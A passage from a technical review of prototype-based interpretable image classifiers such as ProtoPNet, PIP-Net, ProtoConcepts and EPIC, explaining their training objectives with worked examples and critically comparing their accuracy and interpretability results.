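- Every species has the same number of parts, $m$, with weights of 1 for its own parts and 0 for all others.

A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 determines how far the parts may move. Under these conditions, projection can lower the logit of the correct species, or raise the logit of any other species, by at most

$$\Delta = m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big).$$

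If the top two logits are at least $2\Delta$ apart, the prediction can't change.

These requirements are strict. Even with the most favourable $\delta$, about 0.44, a part of another species can move only about a fifth of its distance from the closest patch vector. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is always greater than 2, so with ten parts per species the top two logits must differ by more than $20\log 2$, or about 13.9. This makes the softmax probability of the top species over a million times that of the runner-up. The theorem also assumes weights of 1 and 0, but they are 1 and −0.5 when the network first reaches projection.

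Predictions with a smaller gap can also stay the same after projection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so anyone who uses ProtoPNet has to measure its accuracy after projection. The third stage of training can recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting the weights.

### What later networks changed

A ProtoPNet for 200 species has 2,000 parts, and some of them may show nearly the same feature in related birds. ProtoPShare reduces the number by letting several classes share a part. ProtoPool starts with one pool of parts for all classes and learns during training which parts to assign to each class. Sharing needs fewer parts and suits features that many species have in common, but a shared part is no longer evidence for just one species. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study by Omid Davoodi and others in which sharing made ProtoPool significantly less interpretable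 than ProtoPNet.

ProtoTree arranges the parts in a binary decision tree. Each branching point compares the image with one part, and the similarity determines which branch to follow. The explanation is a series of questions, such as whether the bird has a striped head and then whether it has a yellow wing bar. Because each question has a branch for "no", ProtoTree also uses the absence of a part as evidence, which ProtoPNet's training discourages.

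*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares how consistently the parts of these networks match body parts that people have marked in the CUB-200 photographs. On test images, the average score was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.43 for ProtoPShare, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. Scores vary widely between the parts of each network, but ProtoTree's low average suggests that many of its parts would be hard to describe as "the head" or "the wing".

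TesNet compares vectors by their angle instead of their distance. The patch vectors (1,1) and (4,4) point the same way, so their cosine is 1 even though their squared distance is 18. If the length of a patch vector mainly reflects how strongly a feature appears, ignoring length lets a faint wing bar match a bold one. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) also uses angles, and it gives all vectors the same length. Angle and distance then produce the same ranking, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.

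Deformable ProtoPNet's main innovation is prototypes that can change shape. Each consists of four or nine pieces arranged in a grid. With a rigid grid, a prototype that covers a bird's head and breast would match poorly if the bird turned its head. To avoid this, the network uses the features of each new image to predict how far to move each piece before comparing it with the image. Projection replaces all the pieces of a prototype with vectors from the same photograph, so a person can see them together.

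A piece often ends up between two locations of the feature map, where there is no patch vector, so the network has to combine the neighbouring ones. Halfway between two locations with vectors (1,0) and (0,1), an ordinary average gives (0.5,0.5), whose length of only 0.71 would needlessly lower the similarity. Deformable ProtoPNet averages the squared components and takes their square roots, which gives (0.71,0.71), with a length of 1.

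Movement usually had little effect on accuracy. The exception was a VGG-16 with nine-piece prototypes, where it raised accuracy on uncropped CUB-200 photographs from 67.9% to 73.8%. With four-piece prototypes, the same network reached 76.0% without movement and 75.7% with it. For the ResNets and DenseNets, movement changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Deformable ProtoPNet's advantage over ProtoPNet, which scored 70.3% with VGG-16, must therefore come mostly from its other changes, such as using angles and a stricter training objective. Donnelly and colleagues also noticed that some pieces matched semantically different parts of the image.

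ProtoConcepts, the network of Ma and colleagues, and PIP-Net instead change how a part is displayed, by showing several patches for each one.

### When several parts settle on the same region

ProtoPNet's objective doesn't require the ten parts of a species to differ. The cluster term needs only one part to be close to each image. If the head is the easiest way to tell a clay-colored sparrow from a Brewer's sparrow, each part can easily reduce the classification error by matching it, so several parts can end up matching the head. The score sheet then lists the same evidence repeatedly. Ten identical parts at a squared distance of 0.1 would add up to 24 points, and a person might think the network had checked ten features.

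TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet add a penalty that is smallest when the parts of a class are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Deformable ProtoPNet applies the penalty to all the pieces of all the prototypes in a class, because Donnelly and colleagues found that pieces often duplicated one another. This penalty hardly affected accuracy in most of their tests. It doesn't guarantee orthogonal parts, because it is only one term of the objective, and training can increase it if doing so reduces classification errors.

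Jia and colleagues therefore require the parts of a class to be orthogonal. They attribute the redundancy to neural collapse, which would draw all the parts of a class to the same point. Their network, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), stores the parts of each class as the columns of a matrix $U$ that must satisfy $U^\top U = I$, so every part has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. If a training step breaks this constraint, the method restores it, so two parts of a class can never become identical.

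AMP scores a part $u_k$ by the square of its dot product with a patch vector. It takes the maximum over all locations, multiplies it by a non-negative weight $\sigma_k$ and adds up the results:

$$z = \sum_k \sigma_k \max_i\,(u_k \cdot h_i)^2 .$$

Every class starts with ten parts. Training repeatedly subtracts a small amount from each weight, stopping at zero, which removes parts that contribute little. After training, most bird photographs activate three parts, and car photographs typically activate four.

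Orthogonality alone does not make the parts meaningful. For the patch vector (3,1), the parts (1,0) and (0,1) score 9 and 1. Rotating both parts by 45 degrees, to (0.71,0.71) and (0.71,−0.71), changes the scores to 8 and 2, but the total is still 10. With equal weights and a single patch vector, the classifier's output is therefore the same whether the parts separate "head" from "wing" or mix them. To address this, Jia and colleagues add one penalty for parts whose similarity is spread across the image and another for parts that respond in the same places.

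They then removed one component at a time from an AMP network based on ResNet-50 and tested it on CUB-200:

| Version of AMP | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 76.8 |
| Without compulsory orthogonality | 85.2% | 65.0 |
| Without the penalty for spread-out similarity | 87.0% | 73.2 |
| Without the penalty for overlap | 88.1% | 74.6 |

Consistency measures whether a part marks the same body part in different photographs. Orthogonality clearly improved both scores, but neither measures redundancy. For example, ten parts that all marked the head in every photograph would be perfectly consistent. More direct evidence comes from 50 participants who judged how distinct the regions were, among other things, and rated AMP significantly higher than ProtoPNet and TesNet.

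Neural collapse is a less certain explanation. Measurements of it use the pooled features of whole images, whereas ProtoPNet's parts match individual patch vectors. Hill and colleagues also did not find collapse in a network fine-tuned on birds for the usual length of time. If every patch vector of a species were identical, orthogonal parts would not help much either, because there would be no differences to represent. AMP's success suggests that the patch vectors still differ and that unconstrained parts do not use those differences.

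AMP requires its parts to be orthogonal, but patch vectors from real photographs rarely are, so replacing the parts with them would break the constraint. To explain a prediction, AMP instead retrieves the training patch that responds most strongly to each part. This gives up part of what projection achieves, because the vector used in the computation differs from the vector of the displayed patch, as in a post-hoc method.

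### Parts for a network that stays frozen

ProtoPNet has to retrain the convolutional layers, which takes time and changes the network one may have wanted to explain. ProtoQuant keeps these layers frozen. It first learns a "codebook" of vectors, called codes, from the patch vectors of the training images, without using the labels. Training matches each patch vector to the code closest in angle and moves that code towards it. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has ten times as many codes as there are classes, or 2,000 for CUB-200 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

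A second stage replaces the final layer. At each location, a softmax function turns the cosines between the patch vector and each code into shares that sum to one. A code that clearly fits best gets nearly the whole share, but two identical codes would split it. ProtoQuant takes each code's largest share anywhere in the image and multiplies it by non-negative class weights. On CUB-200 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, freezing the earlier layers shortened a pass through the training data from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds.

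Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data, but projection ties prototypes to the data more closely. The first stage moves each code towards the middle of the patch vectors matched to it, so the code resembles a centroid and may not match any real patch. People see the training patches closest to the code.

Freezing the earlier layers partly answers Boubekki and Clemmensen's objection to built-in prototypes. ProtoQuant keeps the original network's features, so its codes can show how those features are organised. But it replaces the final layer, and the new classifier may still make decisions for different reasons than the old one.

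The codes also make larger datasets feasible. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ProtoQuant reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for InfoDisent. Several classes can share a code there, and the patches closest to one code may come from different kinds of objects.

### Learning parts before knowing the classes

Song and colleagues separate the search for parts from the classes even further with ProtoSSL, which learns a collection of parts from unlabelled data and assigns them to classes later. The method worked on electrocardiograms and sound recordings, but they did not test it on images.

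For ECGs, ProtoSSL learns 1,000 parts. The network measures how similar each recording is to every part, and learns to produce similar patterns of similarities for two recordings of the same patient and different patterns for different patients. Another term in the training objective keeps the parts distinct from one another. Given a labelled dataset, ProtoSSL then scores how well each part separates recordings with a given diagnosis from those without it. The score is the difference between the part's average similarity to each group, divided by the spread of similarities within the groups. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and the spread is 0.3 in both groups, the score is 2.

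ProtoSSL then assigns parts to diagnoses to get the highest total score. Suppose part A scores 2.0 for one diagnosis and 1.9 for another, while part B scores 1.5 and 0.2. Assigning A to the first diagnosis, where it scores highest, leaves B with the second, for a total of 2.2. Swapping them gives 3.4, so ProtoSSL uses that assignment. Finally, it projects each part onto a real recording with its assigned diagnosis and fits a linear classifier.

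On PTB-XL, one of six ECG datasets, ProtoSSL had an average AUC of 0.881 without further training of the network, compared with 0.900 for a prototype network trained directly on the labels. Fine-tuning raised its average AUC to 0.911. ProtoSSL also did well with as few as 256 labelled recordings.

People still preferred the prototypes from the version without fine-tuning. Seven final-year medical students judged 91.4% of them good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of those from the network trained directly on the labels. The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest the test can give for seven participants, so all seven favoured ProtoSSL. The students saw only cases that both networks had classified correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that help with classification but are less representative. One would expect this from ProtoPNet's separation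 term, though a study of ECGs can't confirm it for photographs.

### What built-in prototypes cost in accuracy

A fair comparison uses the same underlying network and the same kind of photographs. Chen and colleagues originally found that ProtoPNet was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the plain network on cropped photographs of birds, although it did better with the two VGG networks. When Donnelly and colleagues retrained it on uncropped photographs, the largest loss was 4.9 points, for ResNet-152. (This leaves out their ResNet-50, because it is unclear whether the plain version had the same earlier training.)

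Recent results are better. Jia and colleagues compared several networks on cropped CUB-200 photographs of 448 by 448 pixels. PMG is a classifier without prototypes, designed specifically to tell similar categories apart.

| Underlying network | Plain | ProtoPNet | TesNet | AMP | PMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
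| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

ProtoPNet now loses at most 1.2 points, and AMP gains 3.3 to 7.7. These gains do not yet show that prototypes improve accuracy, because AMP also benefits from a specialised design and training procedure that the plain networks lack. PMG is a better comparison in this respect, and AMP is 0.3 to 0.8 points behind it. The results for Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, are similar.

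Janusz and colleagues provide a different comparison, because ProtoQuant keeps the network frozen and so can't improve its features. On CUB-200, ProtoQuant lowered the score from 84.5% to 82.5% with ResNet-50 and from 88.4% to 87.6% with ConvNeXt-Tiny. On Stanford Cars, it raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's score slightly, from 92.4% to 92.6%. On ImageNet, the score fell by 3.0 points with ResNet-50 and 1.3 points with ConvNeXt-Large.

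In these results, the network could use many prototypes, more than a person can read. With ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB-200, ProtoQuant reached 87.8% with its full codebook, but 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the highest weights for each species. Further training raised the ten-code version to 86.1%, about 2.3 points below the plain network. ProtoSSL showed a similar trade-off. With 14 parts per diagnosis, it did worse than the same encoder without prototypes on four of the six ECG datasets. On one of these datasets it caught up, but this took 83 parts per diagnosis and at least 8,000 labelled recordings.

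## Concepts shown by several patches instead of one

After projection, each prototype in a ProtoPNet is the vector of one training patch, and a person has to guess from that patch what the network is matching. A patch showing the orange belly of an oriole also contains a rounded outline, the texture of feathers and perhaps part of a branch. Ma and colleagues show an example in which ProtoPNet matched the leg of a least tern to a patch where the feet are barely visible, so the network could be matching the feet or the wings beside them.

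Several patches for the same prototype can narrow down which property it represents. If one shows an orange belly, another an orange shoulder and a third an orange back, they probably share colour rather than shape. This works by elimination, so it can rule out only properties that vary among the patches. Ma and colleagues could conclude only that one set of patches for the bronzed cowbird, which has dark feathers all over, suggests colour and possibly the shape of the belly.

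A prototypical concept is a visual property that a network represents in its feature space and that a person sees through several patches. It can be a region or a direction in that space. A region contains all patch vectors within a certain distance of a centre. With a direction, a patch has more of the property the further its vector extends that way. Patches chosen from a region tend to be ordinary examples of the concept, as with class centroids, while patches chosen by direction tend to be extreme examples, as with class weight vectors.

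### Replacing a point with a ball

ProtoConcepts, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses regions. It replaces each prototype part $p_j$ with a ball that has a centre $c_j$ and a size $r_j$, and computes the similarity as

$$s_j = \max_i \min\left(\log\frac{\|h_i-c_j\|^2+1}{\|h_i-c_j\|^2+\varepsilon},\; \log\frac{r_j+1}{r_j+\varepsilon}\right).$$

The first logarithm is ProtoPNet's similarity, measured from the centre of the ball. The second caps this similarity at its value at the edge of the ball. Ma and colleagues call $r_j$ the radius, but the formula uses it as a squared distance, so the ball's actual radius is $\sqrt{r_j}$. For networks that compare angles, such as TesNet, the cap is a cosine.

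The cap gives every patch vector inside the ball the same score, so any training patch in the ball can illustrate the prototype equally well. One could also display the ten patches closest to an ordinary ProtoPNet part, but their similarities to the part would differ, and the part would still be the vector of a single patch.

A drawback of the cap is that a near-perfect match no longer counts for more than a moderate one. On the earlier score sheet for two sparrows, the clay-colored sparrow's head matched at a squared distance of 0.1, for a similarity of 2.40. With $r_j = 1$ for every part, this falls to 0.69, and the other similarities stay the same. The clay-colored sparrow's total drops from 3.57 to 1.52, while the other sparrow's stays at 0.96, so the probability of "clay-colored sparrow" falls from 93% to 64%. Training can adapt to the cap, but it cannot use differences between patches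 inside the same ball.

The cap also complicates training, because moving a patch vector within the ball doesn't change its score. The derivative there is zero, which gives the network no signal to learn from. Ma and colleagues avoid this by using an approximate derivative that passes through the cap.

They also add two terms to the training objective:

$$\text{Clst}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_{(j)}(x), \qquad \text{Rad} = \sum_j r_j^2 .$$

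Here $d_{(j)}(x)$ is the distance between the $j$-th closest ball of the correct species and the patch vector of image $x$ nearest to that ball. ProtoPNet's cluster term counts only the closest part. If a species has three parts at distances of 0.1, 1 and 4, that term is 0.1, whereas $\text{Clst}_3$ is 5.1, so training also has to bring the other two closer. If it doesn't, many balls end up containing no training patches. The second term, Rad, keeps the balls small so that they don't collect unrelated patches.

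#### Empty balls

ProtoConcepts skips projection. Moving the centre of a ball to a single patch vector would serve no purpose, since the patches already inside the ball illustrate it. But a ball without any training patches has nothing to show, so Ma and colleagues remove it and then readjust the final weights. This step can lower accuracy, as projection can in ProtoPNet. They measured its effect by adding ProtoConcepts to ProtoPool, with up to 202 shared prototypes for the 200 bird species:

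| Initial $r$ | $k$ | Prototypes with patches | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal and adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 61 | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| 4.5 | 10 | 188 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 5.0 | 10 | 202 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 108 | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 85 | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| 4.5 | 1 | 50 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

Accuracy before removal is almost the same in every row. But with $k=1$, about three quarters of the balls were empty, and removing them lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. The network had been relying on prototypes that no training patch could illustrate, which could not be seen from its accuracy before removal.

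With suitable settings, ProtoConcepts is about as accurate as the networks it modifies. On CUB-200, it changed the accuracy of ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool by between −0.9 and +1.2 percentage points, depending on the underlying network.

#### Do more patches help people?

Ma and colleagues tested the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of ten test photographs, participants saw explanations for the two species that the network ranked highest, without the probabilities, and had to say which species it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a significant difference (p = 0.003). ProtoPNet's result was not significantly better than guessing. However, ten photographs are a small sample of a network's decisions. The task also doesn't test whether participants could identify the concept, because they could answer correctly by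 choosing the explanation that looked more like the photograph.

The paper compares the two networks on ruby-throated hummingbirds, whose males have a red throat. ProtoPNet's patch for the male suggests that the part represents the red throat, while the patches from ProtoConcepts suggest a broader concept: a grey head, a red or grey throat, and a white breast. This does not show that people had misread ProtoPNet's patch, because the two networks were trained separately and may have learned different things. The way ProtoConcepts is trained may even have produced the broader concept. Ma and colleagues set $k$ to 10 when they modified ProtoPNet, which has ten parts per species, so training pulls every part towards a patch in every photograph of the species. A part for the red throat would match the females badly, but a part for any throat between a grey head and a white breast would match both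 sexes.

Several patches can also reveal that a concept is incoherent. The patches for one yellow-headed blackbird concept showed yellow heads and black bodies, but also a bird with red and white stripes. Ma and colleagues point out that an analyst who sees this might distrust the concept. A single patch of a yellow head would not have revealed the problem.

### "Sun or dog"

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) traces such mixtures to the use of class labels. Its thought experiment divides clip-art pictures of two children into two classes. The children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and another for the dog.

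A network trained like ProtoPNet can use a single part for a class whose pictures contain either a sun or a dog. Training adjusts both the patch vectors and the parts, so it can move the vectors for suns and dogs to the same place in feature space and put the part there. The part then matches every picture in the class and none in the other class, so the classification error and the cluster term are both low. Someone shown only a sun as the illustration would not understand why the part matches a dog. The same could happen with red-winged blackbirds, where one part could stand for "red shoulder or brown streaks".

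PIP-Net is designed to keep such concepts apart. Each channel of its feature map is a prototype, so the prototypes are directions along the axes of the feature space rather than separate vectors. At every location, a softmax turns the channel values into shares $z_{i,d}$ that add up to one. A channel's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the image, and a linear layer with non-negative weights adds up the presence scores for each class.

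#### Learning from two views of the same patch

Before using any class labels, PIP-Net trains the channels on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, for example with different colours or a different crop. Nauta and colleagues choose changes after which a person would still consider the two copies similar. The alignment loss compares the shares $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ at corresponding locations of the two copies:

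$$L_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(z'_i\cdot z''_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of locations. If the shares of two channels are (0.9,0.1) in one copy and (0.8,0.2) in the other, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If both copies have (0.5,0.5), they agree perfectly, but the loss is higher, at 0.69. It reaches zero only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same channel.

Assigning every patch of every photograph to one channel would also bring this loss to zero. PIP-Net therefore adds a second loss,

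$$L_T = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_b p_{b,d}\Big)+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $p_{b,d}$ is the presence score of channel $d$ in image $b$ of the current training batch, $D$ is the number of channels and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A channel that appears nowhere in the batch adds a large penalty. If its presence scores sum to 1, its contribution to the sum is about 0.27, and at 5 it is practically zero. Beyond that point it hardly matters how common the channel is, which leaves room for frequent concepts such as sky and rare ones such as an unusual beak.

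After ten passes through the training data, PIP-Net adds the classification error to the objective and trains the whole network for another 60.

Changing the colours of a sun doesn't turn it into a dog, so the alignment loss doesn't push the network to merge the two, but it doesn't prevent a merger either. If one channel responded to both suns and dogs in all copies, and the other channels responded to the remaining patches, both losses could still be close to zero. PIP-Net removes the pressure towards mixed concepts during the first stage of training, but the classification error in the second stage could bring some of it back.

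### Comparing concepts with annotated body parts

CUB-200 includes the positions of 15 body parts in its photographs, so researchers can check whether a prototype consistently matches the same part. Nauta and colleagues take the ten patches that best match a prototype, each 32 by 32 pixels, and note which annotated parts lie inside. The prototype's purity is the share of these patches that contain its most frequent body part. If seven contain the beak and three contain only the tail, the purity is 0.7.

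PIP-Net's average purity on test images was 0.93 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.65 with ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 score is the fairer one to compare with earlier prototype networks, which also used a ResNet and scored between 0.14 and 0.46. It is still clearly higher than theirs, but more than half of the difference between ProtoPNet's 0.46 and PIP-Net's 0.93 comes with the switch from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Tiny.

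Training without labels produced only part of this result. After that first stage, purity was only 0.60 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.29 with ResNet-50, the latter lower than ProtoPNet's. Class labels can encourage mixed concepts, as the thought experiment shows, but adding training with labels made the concepts purer on average here.

Purity measures only whether a prototype's matches show the same body part, and a concept can be consistent in other ways. A prototype for anything bright blue would be easy for people to understand, but it would score badly if it matched heads in some photographs and wings in others. A prototype that matched heads of every colour and shape would score perfectly. Several annotated points lie close together on a bird's head, so a small square can contain more than one. Because the measure uses only the ten best matches, a prototype for "sun or dog" would look pure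 if those ten were all suns.

In another test, Nauta and colleagues avoided this last problem by including every patch with a presence score above 0.5. They used PartImageNet, a collection of photographs from 158 ImageNet classes in which people have outlined the parts of objects. On average, 92% of a prototype's patches overlapped the same part. PIP-Net's accuracy on this dataset was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

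#### An independent comparison

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions. All three used a ResNet-50 with a 7 by 7 feature map, although PIP-Net normally uses a finer 28 by 28 map. Besides birds and cars, the datasets included NICO, which shows ten kinds of animals in varied surroundings, and AWA2, where the network must recognise 49 visible attributes of animals. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of active prototypes per image. A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in that image.

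| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 70.2% / 1,348 | 67.3% / 168 | 74.0% / 68 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.6% / 1,198 | 83.3% / 170 | 85.8% / 69 |
| NICO | 90.0% / 16 | 89.9% / 3 | 91.4% / 71 |
| AWA2 | 43.9% / 184 | 46.3% / 88 | 62.4% / 70 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on every dataset. It had by far the fewest active prototypes for birds and cars, but the most for NICO. Its count stays near 70 whatever the images show, so it may reflect the network's design more than the number of concepts in a picture. Nauta and colleagues counted only about 12 prototypes per bird photograph with a ResNet-50, but they used the finer feature map and ignored prototypes with no weight in the final layer.

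Schlinge and colleagues also found that PIP-Net's prototypes respond in clearly different places within an image, and conclude that the prototypes represent distinct and meaningful properties. The softmax function makes this separation likely, because it forces the prototypes' scores at each location to add up to one, so two prototypes cannot both score above 0.5 there. The different locations show that the prototypes are not duplicates, but each prototype could still mix several concepts.

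Slight changes in brightness, colour, noise or image compression affected PIP-Net's prototypes least. This is a strength, but an unsurprising one, because the network learns from altered copies of images. However, ProtoPNet's prototypes matched regions with less background. Schlinge and colleagues explain that backgrounds often occur with many classes, which makes them suitable for shared prototypes such as those in ProtoPool and PIP-Net. A prototype that matches leaves may be consistent and still be a poor reason for classifying a bird as a sparrow.

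### Splitting a mixed prototype

People can also correct mixed concepts after training. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method that splits one PIP-Net prototype into two.

To find prototypes that may need splitting, the method takes the patches that best match each prototype and connects pairs with similar feature vectors. It then searches for groups in which every patch is connected to every other. A prototype with two separate groups probably mixes two concepts, and the less similar the groups are, the sooner the method suggests splitting it. A user then labels the patches as concept A, concept B or something else.

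To split the channel, YoursProtoP copies the filter that produces it, along with the channel's class weights. It freezes the rest of the network and trains the original filter to respond to A and the copy to respond to B. Both filters also learn to respond weakly to patches that belong to other prototypes. The softmax function helps separate the two channels, because raising one channel's share lowers the other's. The method then resets the two channels' class weights and trains them for one more pass. In one example from CUB-200, a prototype that had matched both heads and wings was split into one for heads and one for wings.

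Splitting ten prototypes this way raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. The purity increase applies only to the ten prototypes the method selected, out of several hundred. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds assembled from interchangeable parts, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, so it may not be possible to split all of a network's impure prototypes without losing accuracy.

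Michalski and colleagues also had 18 people split ten prototypes for each of three datasets. In the bird dataset, participants judged 91.7% of the selected prototypes inconsistent. These inconsistent prototypes had an average purity of 0.84, so a prototype can have high purity and still look mixed to people. After the split, participants rated 88.3% of the prototypes as more consistent. But they chose the two groups themselves and may have expected an improvement, and a smaller group of patches often looks more uniform anyway. Comparing the result with a random split would show how much of the improvement comes from the method.

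People did not always agree on what the two concepts were. Their labels for patches agreed 89% of the time for photographs of birds, but only 50% for cats and dogs. Michalski and colleagues suggest that some prototypes for cats and dogs contained more than two concepts.

Splitting a prototype in two changes the network to make it easier to understand. If the original network treated heads and wings as the same thing, then a set of patches showing both illustrated its prototype accurately, even if the set looked confusing. The two prototypes produced by the split accurately describe only the new network.

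### Purer channels for a frozen network

The channels of an ordinary network are often hard to interpret, and somebody who wants to explain an existing classifier cannot retrain them. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) look for axes in the existing feature space that are easier to interpret. The method multiplies every patch vector by a learned matrix $U$ and the class weights by its inverse, so the logits stay the same. Only $U$ is trained.

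EPIC illustrates each new channel with the five training images that activate it most. It adjusts $U$ to increase the purity of these images as ProDG defines it, which is highest when no other channel is active where the channel peaks. This measure doesn't use annotated body parts, unlike the purity measure for PIP-Net's prototypes. Training begins with 100 images per channel and gradually reduces the number to five. The images are selected again every two passes because changing $U$ changes which ones activate a channel most.

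EPIC explains a prediction by showing the training images for the channels that contributed most to the logit of the predicted class, with boxes marking where each channel is active.

InfoDisent, an earlier method by Struski and others, also separates the channels of a pretrained network, but it replaces the final layer with a modified one that needs training. This changes the predictions, so InfoDisent's concepts explain a new classifier built on the old features, as ProtoQuant's do. In the comparison by Borycki and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labelled 80.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, both by itself and with EPIC. Its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with InfoDisent. With ConvNeXt-Large, the gap was only 1.6 points.

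Borycki and colleagues repeated the task from the ProtoConcepts study, in which people guess which of two classes the network chose. With EPIC, 60 participants were right 55.0% of the time for birds. This was significantly better than guessing, but lower than InfoDisent's 64.7% and the 60.0% reported for PIP-Net, though the studies had different participants and explained different networks. InfoDisent also did slightly better than EPIC on ImageNet.

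In a second task, participants saw an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For birds, they recognised 61.1% of the correct predictions but only 29.4% of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions had been wrong, they would have done worse than chance. Participants also tended to believe wrong predictions when shown other types of explanation, mostly to a lesser degree.

### Why unchanged predictions do not identify the concepts

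EPIC leaves every prediction unchanged, but this doesn't show that its axes are the network's own concepts, because any rotation of the feature space preserves the logits if the class weights are rotated with it. Suppose an image has the pooled features (3,4) and a class has the weights (1,2). The logit is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives the features (−4,3) and the weights (−2,1), and the logit is 8 + 3 = 11. Rotating the original pair by about 53 degrees in the other direction gives the features (5,0) and the weights (2.2,0.4), and the logit is 11 + 0 = 11.

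The general reason is a cancellation. If $h$ is the feature vector and $w$ is the weight vector written as a row, then

$$(wU^{-1})(Uh) = w\,(U^{-1}U)\,h = wh$$

for every invertible matrix $U$. Average pooling doesn't interfere, because it is linear too. A feature space with 512 dimensions can rotate in 130,816 independent ways, and all the resulting sets of axes give exactly the same predictions, including axes chosen at random. The identical accuracy of 80.8% confirms that the software computes the cancellation correctly, but it is no evidence for one set of axes over another.

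The explanations depend on the choice of axes. In the example, the first channel contributes 3 of the 11 points with the original axes, 8 after the quarter turn and all 11 after the other rotation. EPIC also sets negative pooled values to zero when it ranks the channels. After the quarter turn, it would therefore ignore the first channel, whose value of −4 and weight of −2 produce those 8 points, and show only the other channel.

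There is some reason to treat the original channels as special, because earlier layers usually replace negative values with zero separately in each channel, and this step would give different results with other axes. But no such step occurs between the last feature map and the logits, so the final layer gives no reason to prefer the original axes.

High purity doesn't prove that two channels represent different concepts. EPIC allows $U$ to be either a rotation or any invertible matrix, and an invertible matrix can separate patches that are nearly the same. For example, the patch vectors (3,4) and (4,3) are only 16 degrees apart, but an invertible matrix can map them to (1,0) and (0,1), which makes them look like perfect examples of two unrelated concepts. In 512 dimensions, this works for any 512 patch vectors as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. Requiring five images per channel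 makes this harder, and allowing only rotations rules it out because rotations preserve angles.

Testing the axes on photographs that were not used to choose them would give better evidence that the axes describe how the features are organised. If they do, purity should stay high on the new photographs and be clearly higher than when the same procedure is run on an untrained network. Repeating the training from different starting matrices should also produce roughly the same concepts.

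Showing what a channel responds to requires changing the image. Switching off the channel in the final layer would not help, because the logit then falls by exactly that channel's contribution, whatever the choice of axes. If a channel's patches suggest a red throat, recolouring the throat in a photograph should lower this channel's activation much more than the others, and recolouring the wing should hardly affect it. FunnyBirds allows similar experiments because researchers can remove single body parts from its artificial birds. In tests on this dataset with a ResNet-50, EPIC equalled the best of the methods that Borycki and colleagues compared it with. These tests measure how well an explanation identifies the important body parts. Repeating them with randomly rotated axes would show how much of EPIC's score depends on the particular concepts it finds.

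## How prototypes differ from saliency maps and concept vectors

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a male red-winged blackbird perched among reeds. A saliency map would show which parts of the photograph are evidence for the label. A concept vector would show whether a property someone has named, such as "red", counts in favour of the label. A prototype would show what the bird, or a part of it, resembles.

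A tiny hypothetical network can show what each leaves out. It divides the photograph into four locations and describes each location by three features: redness, darkness and reeds. The patch vectors are (4,2,0) for the shoulder, (0,4,0) for the body, (0,0,4) for the reeds and (0,0,0) for the sky. The class weight vector is (2,1,1) and the constant is zero.

The local logits are 10 for the shoulder, 4 for the body, 4 for the reeds and 0 for the sky, and their average, 4.5, is the photograph's logit. A saliency map displays the four local logits as colours. It shows that the reeds contribute as much as the bird's body, even if nobody suspected this beforehand. But the map leaves out that 8 of the shoulder's 10 points come from redness and 2 from darkness.

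To find the concept vector, somebody collects pictures of red things and finds that their features lie in the direction (1,0,0). Increasing the redness of the pooled features by a small amount raises the logit by twice that amount, so red favours the class. In this network the same is true of every photograph, including those of the brown females, so the result doesn't show whether this bird has any red on it, or where. Somebody would also have to think of testing "reeds" to discover the role of the reeds.

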